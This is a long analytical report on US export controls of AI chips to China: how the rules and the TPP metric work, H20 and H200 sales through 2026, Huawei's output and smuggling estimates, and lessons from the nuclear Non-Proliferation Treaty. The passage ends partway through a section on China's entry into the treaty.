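# Exclusionary chip controls and compute regimes that include China

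## What are AI chip controls, and what would a regime that includes China be?

AI chip controls are legal restrictions on the sale of the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI systems. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022 and has brought some of its allies into parts of the system. The stated reasons are military. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the first rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and said it aimed to limit China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its armed forces. That aim concerns how China might use AI and has little to do with how safely anyone builds it.

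Researchers have proposed international agreements to reduce the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Baker (2023) raised two possible rules in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Developers might need an independent auditor's approval before beginning a very large training run, or they might have to stop training a model once its skill at cyberattack reaches an agreed level. Such an agreement would need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others are complying, because a state that cannot catch cheating quickly has a reason to cheat first.

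Many of these proposals rely on the same chips that the United States is withholding from China. Withholding them could therefore rule out such an agreement, delay it or help to bring it about.

### Why computing power is a possible point of control

A chip is generally smaller than a postage stamp and holds billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. AI chips, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia, are high-performance versions built for data centres. Developers wire thousands of them together to get computing power, or compute, which is one of the main inputs to an AI system, alongside data, algorithms and skilled people.

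AI chips are physical objects, whereas anyone who holds a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can give away a copy and still have it. This difference matters to governments. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) named four related properties of compute. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to supply them, and quantifiable because an inspector can count them and add up their speeds. The fourth property is that very few firms can make them.

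That last property gives a handful of governments their power. Nvidia, in the United States, designs the leading chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of advanced AI chips, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), a proposal for an American-led agreement on AI. TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuit patterns, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Japan and South Korea hold key intellectual property or produce key inputs, such as chipmaking equipment and the wafers on which factories build chips. South Korea's Samsung is also one of TSMC's two serious competitors. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 percent of the supply chain's total value.

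Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. By that measure, chips are easier to withhold than nuclear equipment.

Belfield assumed that AI systems would keep improving mainly through more compute, as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which used about 10,000 times as much training compute. He accepted that his proposals would lose much of their value if better algorithms or training spread over scattered sites broke that link. Sastry and colleagues added that some dangerous specialised models need little compute. They also listed evasion and "decoupling" among the risks of controlling compute. Decoupling here means that the excluded party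 builds its own supply chain. One of the main disagreements in the debate is whether China is building its own because of the controls.

### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before anyone may sell, ship or pass on a listed item abroad. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government the power to impose these controls. The Act covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so American jurisdiction over a chip continues after the first sale.

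To know whether it needs a licence, a seller must establish what the item is, where it is going and who will receive it. The Commerce Control List describes items by technical features, and entry 3A090 covers most AI chips of concern. Destinations fall into country groups. The Entity List names foreign companies and persons whose activities the government considers contrary to US security or foreign policy. If a licence is needed, the bureau reviews the application under a published policy, which may favour approval, favour refusal or call for a case-by-case decision. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It applied the same presumption to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries, even when they take delivery elsewhere. It set a presumption of approval for most other destinations.

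The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extend US export controls to some chips made abroad. A rule that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss most chips from Taiwan. Under the FDP rules, a foreign-made chip comes under US law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. An AI chip must also match the listed types, and someone in the transaction must know that it is bound for a covered country or company. For example, if a Chinese firm designs a fast AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan, the chip needs a US licence because the factory's tools embody American technology, even though no American company takes part in the sale.

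The United States first used the foreign direct product rule against China's chip industry in 2020, when it targeted the telecommunications company Huawei. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule to equipment for making advanced chips, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Washington also negotiated terms with Japan and the Netherlands so that their controls on chipmaking equipment would match its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

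These controls are easy to change, which matters for any later agreement. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the rescission left the underlying legal authority intact, so a president can tighten or loosen the controls without asking Congress for a new law. A president could therefore easily offer China access to chips and later withdraw the offer.

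Sales controls also give governments little information about what happens to chips after they are sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the abilities that the rules assume officials have: checking who uses a chip after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping a restricted buyer from getting the same computing power through remote access (using chips in someone else's data centre over a network) or by combining slower chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities, and an agreement with China would need most of them too.

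### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, the US rules use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), defined it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. Published speeds normally include this doubling already, so in practice one multiplies the published speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.

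For the H100, NVIDIA publishes a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. An asterisk beside the figure matters here. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its computing cluster, explains that the figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic, and that the speed without it is half as high. The US definition counts only the full calculation. So:

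989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The main licensing threshold is a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations. A chip reaches the threshold at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the H100 scores more than three times the threshold. Using 8-bit operations gives the same score, because the speed doubles when the bit length halves.

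A second threshold covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. The bureau added this density measure in 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below the earlier limits. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed the controls by allowing case-by-case review of exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, provided that the chips meet a limit on memory speed and the applicant satisfies certain conditions. The formula does not refer to nationality, so an agreement that included China could use it too.

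### Denial, conditional access and an inclusive regime

People who argue about chip policy often use "controls" for several different arrangements. One question separates them: what could China do to gain access?

Under denial, suppliers withhold chips from China because of which country it is, and nothing it does about AI safety would earn it any. Denial can still be partial, and it can change. The Congressional Research Service reported that in July 2025 the United States lifted licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. China gained that access through a concession on mineral exports, not through anything it did about AI safety. The change of January 2026 is a harder case because it attaches conditions to sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors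 Exported to China* (2026) shows that those conditions fall on the companies applying for licences. They give the Chinese government no safety standard it could meet to secure supply.

Under conditional access, China could get chips or computing services for as long as it met stated, checkable conditions. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would work this way. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. China would have to regulate its own developers and let the agency monitor the result. Conditional access need not give China any say in the terms, because a group of suppliers could write and revise the conditions alone.

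China could join an inclusive regime. As a member, it would take on duties and receive benefits under rules that also bind the other members. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one possible component, in which members keep a common list of countries subject to export controls, and sales to those countries require a licence from an international authority. Another is a registry of who owns each AI chip and where it is. A regime that includes China would not necessarily allow free trade in chips. It would still have export controls, but they would apply to non-parties (states that have not joined) and perhaps to members expelled for breaking the rules.

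The last two arrangements can overlap, since supply may depend on membership. O'Keefe's plan would begin with the United States and its allies and would be open to most states willing to accept its terms, but he left undecided whether only democracies could join. If so, the plan would amount, from Beijing's side, to denial by a larger group of countries.

Both also carry the risk, which denial avoids, that a country accepts the chips, then leaves the agreement and keeps them. O'Keefe asked for benefits that survive such a defection without arming the defector, and conceded that nobody had yet designed the tools to do this.

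### Three claims about denial and cooperation

One argument against the controls is that denying China chips rules out later cooperation. On this view, China learns from the controls that depending on foreign chips is dangerous, so it builds its own, and a promise of access is then worth little. It also learns to treat American talk of safety as a cover for rivalry. It is hard to show that the controls caused any of this. In 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, China announced a policy of leading every part of the semiconductor supply chain by 2030. The Congressional Research Service set that history beside the argument that controls encourage self-reliance. The claim needs evidence that denial sped up the effort or changed what China would accept.

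*Denying a state chips creates the leverage needed to get its cooperation.* O'Keefe wrote that the ability to exclude states from chips and data centres "undergirds the whole agreement", and Belfield treated access to chips as a key incentive for taking part. The reasoning is that a state compares a deal with what it would get by refusing, and denial makes refusing less attractive. But this leverage works only if suppliers would lift the restriction in return for compliance, and it weakens as the excluded country's own chips improve. O'Keefe acknowledged that if China succeeds in building an independent industry, his scheme "would be seriously weakened unless China was admitted". The argument also has a gap, because a supplier could sell chips under conditions and keep the power to withhold them without using it.

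*Cooperation depends on shared fear of AI risks and hardly on chips.* Governments accept intrusive inspection only when they are frightened enough. Baker's nuclear history lends this some support. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and the shock led governments to strengthen the inspection system considerably. Baker judged in 2023 that states would not accept verification as burdensome for AI as for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a low priority, but that this might change as the dangers became more pressing. He did not think fear would be enough, however, and recommended starting early on methods of checking chips, so that they would be ready when the political will appeared.

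The claims are not strict alternatives, since fear might lead China to negotiate and chips might determine the terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a list of preparatory steps, recommends both keeping advanced chipmaking within a small group of countries and avoiding actions that would make an agreement harder to reach. A government can follow both pieces of advice only if the first claim is wrong that denial makes an agreement harder to reach.

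These three views lead to different predictions, though. If denying China chips rules out cooperation, China should become less willing to discuss limits and inspection as the controls tighten. If denying chips provides leverage, offers of chips should change China's position, but less so as it produces more of its own. If China's position depends on its fear of AI, it should change in response to accidents, warnings and the advice of China's own scientists, whatever Washington does about chips.

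## What can China buy and make under the controls at the end of 2026?

At the end of 2026, Chinese companies can legally buy few of the AI chips that American companies design, and none of the best. Chinese manufacturers now supply most of the AI chips sold in the country, but their total output has far less computing power than Nvidia's. Smugglers have filled part of the gap. The Chinese government has also contributed to the shortage by turning away many of the chips that the US government approved for sale.

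### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips and the tools for making them, and the Commerce Department tightened the controls in October 2023. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI. The three-tier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did not affect this trade because nobody enforced it.

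In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales. It relented in July, and Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

President Trump made a larger offer in December 2025. He said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 was then about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department set out the terms in January 2026, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists them:

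- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- A third party in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security.
- Chips that entered the United States on their way to China faced a 25 percent tariff, which is how the government collected its payment.

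Washington did not loosen its controls on chipmaking tools in a comparable way. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines from the Dutch toolmaker ASML. It can still buy older equipment, and ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

### What Beijing let in

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, and none had shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from licensing records released by a congressional committee chairman. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but reportedly pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Beijing wanted them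 to use domestic chips and reportedly also worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States.

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

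Kessler's description soon went out of date. Nvidia reported selling China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. Financial Express cited Reuters reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, because H100s cost about $25,000 each in the smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips.

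Trump also said in November 2026 that the United States could allow sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China in "two years or three years", when Nvidia would have something newer. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* noted that his term ends in January 2029, so a later president might have to make the decision.

Congress was moving towards tighter rules. Its members had become angrier about smuggling, and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was under investigation for sending chips to China. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland, though Lau and colleagues described the ban on the most advanced chips as permanent.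 The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips sent abroad. The Match Act would push allies to restrict more chipmaking tools, including some of the older lithography machines that China still buys.

### What a market share leaves out

TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026. It expects the foreign share to fall from 34 percent to 21 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reported that TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 percent of the country's market for high-end AI chips, up from 45 percent in 2025. As recently as December 2025, the firm had expected only about 50 percent.

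Some arithmetic suggests that the 90 percent Chinese share reflects a smaller total market than was forecast earlier, rather than a sudden leap in Chinese production. Suppose the 2025 market was 100 chips, 45 of themChinese. In December 2025 TrendForce expected the market to grow by more than 60 percent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. That would mean about 160 chips, 80 of them Chinese. The newer forecast has Chinese shipments growing by about 83 percent, to 82 chips. If those are 90 percent of the market, the whole market is only about 91 chips.

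The forecast for Chinese chips therefore barely changed, while the forecast for foreign chips fell from about 80 to 9. This calculation assumes that TrendForce counted the same things in the same way both times. If it did, the Chinese share rose mainly because TrendForce expected far fewer foreign chips, and China would install slightly fewer high-end chips than in 2025.

Market share also doesn't measure chip quality. If analysts count units, a weak chip adds as much to the total as a strong one. Li (2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia remained dominant in the most demanding work even as domestic suppliers passed half of the market. A high share doesn't mean that buyers have enough chips, either. TrendForce itself concluded in *2026 China AI Chip Industry* that the gap between China's demand for computing power and its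 supply was widening.

### How much Huawei can make

To compare total computing power, Epoch AI converts each company's output into "H100-equivalents". It divides a chip's total processing performance by an H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips, equal to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

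Most of that gap comes from the chips themselves. Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Under the formula in the US rules, it scores about 8,000, roughly half the score of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware rated one version of the Ascend 950 above the H100, but warned that nobody could verify one of the comparisons because it used 4-bit operations, which Nvidia's chips of that generation do not perform natively. Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips but uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system.

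Output is also limited because Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's processors, seems to have spare factory space. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them.

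Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows how Huawei copes:

| Chips expected in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | slower memory that is easier to obtain |
| 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| 80,000 | other smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. China's memory production is growing quickly, but Epoch AI expects weak processors to become the main obstacle as memory becomes easier to get. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does.

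Earlier forecasts give some reason for caution. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations argument for keeping the controls, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and called this double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000. The public estimates were too low, but the gap between Huawei and Nvidia hardly narrowed because Nvidia's output grew so fast.

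A count by the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, which Tom's Hardware reported, suggests that Chinese companies other than Huawei together shipped roughly as many AI chips as Huawei did in 2025. If those chips were as powerful as Huawei's and the proportions held in 2026, total Chinese output would still be less than 8 percent of Nvidia's.

By May, Washington had approved nearly 880,000 H200s, but Beijing kept most of them out of the mainland, at least for a time, to protect its own chipmakers. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so the approved chips would have added about as much computing power as everything Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

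### Smuggled chips and the total

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips named in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to reach about 530,000. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000.

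Two other estimates are similar, but they add less support than they seem to. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used some of the think tank's assumptions about dealers. An error in those assumptions would affect all three estimates.

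Customs records provide separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Huang also conceded to Congress in December 2026 that smugglers were getting restricted chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had sold chips to customers it expected to divert them.

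Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to China, including the chips that China made itself, and 72 percent went to the United States. Its smuggling study implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, based on what Chinese companies appear to use. Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centres, a practice that the Commerce Department began to restrict in November 2026.

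### What the controls are for

Keeping a technological lead is now as prominent an aim of the controls as slowing China's military modernisation. In November 2025 Trump said that only the United States should have the most advanced chips, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*. His later remark about selling Blackwells once they are out of date follows the same reasoning.

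The H200 policy added a commercial aim. Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Huang had long argued that keeping Nvidia out of China would only help its Chinese competitors. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* called the risk of giving Huawei a protected home market the strongest argument against tighter rules. But Beijing has already given Huawei much of that protection by restricting the H20 and the H200 after Washington agreed to their sale.

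None of these rules, including the conditions on the H200, offered China chips in return for safer AI practices. A Chinese developer could not qualify for more chips by testing its models for dangerous abilities, nor could the Chinese government by admitting inspectors. Trump's condition for selling Blackwells was that Nvidia have a better chip. In May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to an easing of the controls, according to former US officials cited by The Korea Times. In September 2026, the US trade representative said that export controls had not come up in that month's talks on AI safety.

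Nobody has directly tested the claim that withholding chips gives Washington leverage over AI safety. Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 is only weak evidence against it, because Washington was offering an ageing chip, with a 25 percent charge, under licences it could stop granting at any time. Chinese demand for better chips remains strong, and in 2025 Blackwells were the most sought-after chips on the black market. A reliable supply of Blackwells might interest Beijing more.

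An offer to trade chips for safety commitments may soon become harder to make, because the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips. American negotiators would then need Congress's consent as well as Beijing's.

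## How did the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exchange restraint for access?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) trades restraint for access, a kind of exchange that Washington has not offered Beijing over chips. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, they got a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that other members would help them use it. Governments began signing the treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. SWP (2026), a German foreign-policy institute, counts 191 members, five of them with the status of nuclear-weapon states.

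Nuclear trade needed such a bargain because civilian nuclear technology can also produce material for bombs. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also enrich uranium far enough for a weapon. A working reactor produces plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the spent fuel. The United States first responded to this problem by keeping its knowledge secret. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) describes how both superpowers abandoned secrecy in the 1950s and began sharing nuclear technology with allies, including France and China. Soon afterwards the two superpowers worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would place safeguards on such help.

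### What the articles exchange

Articles I and II contain the restraint. Under Article I, countries with nuclear weapons may not transfer them, or control over them, to anyone, or help a country without them to build any. Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons may not make or receive them, or seek help in making them. The treaty's text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a country cannot avoid the ban by saying its device is for a peaceful use such as digging canals.

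To verify compliance, Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whether they imported it or made it. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Article III also bars every member from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to any country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards.

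The export rule allowed members to sell to countries outside the treaty, and suppliers generally took it to require safeguards only on what they sold and on material produced with it. An outsider could therefore buy a reactor and accept inspections of it while keeping inspectors out of a plant it had built itself. Joining the treaty would have brought such a buyer more inspection but little extra access.

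The benefit is in Article IV, which affirms an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. This promise is limited, since the article sets no quantity or price and does not oblige any company to sell a particular reactor to a particular buyer. But the article also does not exclude enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can build plants for either under inspection and come close to a bomb without breaking a rule. Article V promised cheap nuclear explosions for civil engineering, but nobody ever supplied them.

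Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline, and no inspector checks compliance. The resulting inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states is a standing complaint against the treaty. In spring 2026, the review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it tested its first bomb in October 1964. India, which did not test until 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would need the votes of a majority of the members, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

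A member can leave the treaty under Article X by giving three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty does not require a departing member to return the reactors or materials it acquired as a member, which is the problem O'Keefe raised about chips.

Access in return for restraint is only part of the bargain. Each country also gives up the bomb in return for its neighbours doing the same. Egypt or Sweden might value that even if it never bought a reactor. Suppliers can't sell or withhold this benefit as they can fuel, and its existence makes it harder to estimate what the promise of access achieved.

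### One reactor sale, step by step

A member without nuclear weapons that wants to buy a large power reactor already took on obligations when it joined the treaty. Article III required it to start negotiating a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and to bring the agreement into force within eighteen months. Under the agency's standard agreement, the country declares all its nuclear material and provides the design of each facility. Inspectors then visit to check the declaration.

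The seller needs an export licence from its own government. Officials check that the buyer's safeguards agreement is in force, and they normally ask the buyer's government to promise in writing to use the reactor peacefully, protect the material from theft, and ask before passing anything on to another country. When the fuel is shipped, both governments report it to the IAEA, which can compare the two reports.

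Once the fuel arrives, inspectors keep books on it much as an auditor does on a warehouse. For each accounting period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Accounting for nuclear material is fairly easy at a power reactor. Fuel comes in large assemblies with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them and should find none missing. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has opened the reactor or moved spent fuel out of its pond.

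Reprocessing and enrichment plants are much harder to audit than reactors, because the material passes through them as liquid, powder or gas and every measurement has some error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. At a reprocessing plant that handled 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1 percent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Supplying a country with a reactor therefore gives it a very different kind of access from supplying the means to make or reprocess the fuel, although Article IV covers both.

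The agency also aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. These intervals roughly follow the time a country would need to turn each material into a weapon.

If the numbers do not add up, or the country refuses entry, the inspectors report to the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of representatives of 35 governments. The board can demand an explanation, find the country in breach, stop the agency's assistance, ask for the return of equipment the agency supplied, and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and those five are also the treaty's nuclear-weapon states.

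*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, lists three factors that may decide whether a verified agreement is viable: the ability to detect a significant violation, the speed of detection, and the response. North Korea's case shows that the response can fail even when detection succeeds. Ford, a former US official, recounts that North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993 after it was caught doing undeclared plutonium work. It suspended the withdrawal just before it was due to take effect, then completed it in January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. It tested a bomb in 2006.

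Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, concluded that nobody could rely on safeguards to react quickly enough to a diversion, and that governments had not agreed on how to treat suspected violators. Enforcement is also uneven. Kaplow (2015) argued that governments decide whether to punish a violator based partly on which other nonproliferation agreements it has joined, because they take this as a sign of whether punishment would change its behaviour.

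After Iraq nearly succeeded in building a nuclear weapon, the IAEA also tried to inspect sites that countries had not declared. Under its 1997 Additional Protocol, a country gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but members can decline to sign it.

### How suppliers added denial

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. IAEA inspectors had never monitored the reactor. Eliza Gheorghe, who studies the nuclear market, argues that competition among suppliers played a key role in India's programme. A supplier that demands strict terms can lose the contract to one that doesn't, and in the 1970s other buyers seemed likely to exploit this as India had.

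The United States and Canada then threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from countries that had not ratified the treaty. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had secretly told Japan that Washington did not want it to ratify, because he hoped to keep China unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions. He now changed that advice too, and Japan ratified in 1976. Staying out had become more dangerous at about the same time as joining had become easier, so Japan's decision cannot show what effect the threat to withhold supplies would have had alone.

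Suppliers also had to stop undercutting one another. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group could therefore include France, which had not joined the NPT. In 1978 it published common rules under which exporters would require safeguards and a promise from buyers not to use the exports for nuclear explosives, and would show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The rules are political commitments, which each government applies through its own export licences.

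The suppliers' restraint limited what even the treaty's own members could obtain. A country could accept inspection of all its nuclear material, as Article III required, and suppliers might still refuse it a reprocessing plant. They had decided among themselves that some technology was too dangerous to provide in return for a promise not to build nuclear weapons, even with inspectors present.

In 1992 the group closed the gap in Article III's export rule by agreeing to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. A country without recognised nuclear-weapon status now had to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities before it could buy a reactor or fuel. The United States had written a similar condition into its law in 1978. India, Pakistan and Israel, which had each kept some facilities closed to inspectors, could no longer buy new reactors from the group's members on the old terms.

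The 1992 rule made the treaty's exchange much firmer, but about 140 countries had already joined by 1990, when outsiders could still buy from at least some suppliers under partial safeguards. Fear of the rule therefore cannot explain why most members joined.

The group later made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. In September 2008, after three years of American lobbying, it allowed members to sell to India without full-scope safeguards. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty, but it agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under permanent IAEA inspection, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

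Supporters of the exemption could point out that access had opened reactors to inspection after decades of denial had failed to do so. Critics replied that India had gained the main civilian benefit of membership without accepting its central duty, and that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for weapons. Both arguments have merit. The exemption did extend inspection, but it also showed other holdouts that a large country with support in Washington could wait for better terms. Waiting has not worked for every holdout, since Pakistan asked the group for similar treatment and did not get it.

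### China's route into the treaty

For more than two decades, China attacked the NPT as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly. It had practical reasons to complain, since the Soviet Union had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s and then withdrawn, and China had built its bomb without further Soviet help. China also stayed out of the IAEA until 1984.

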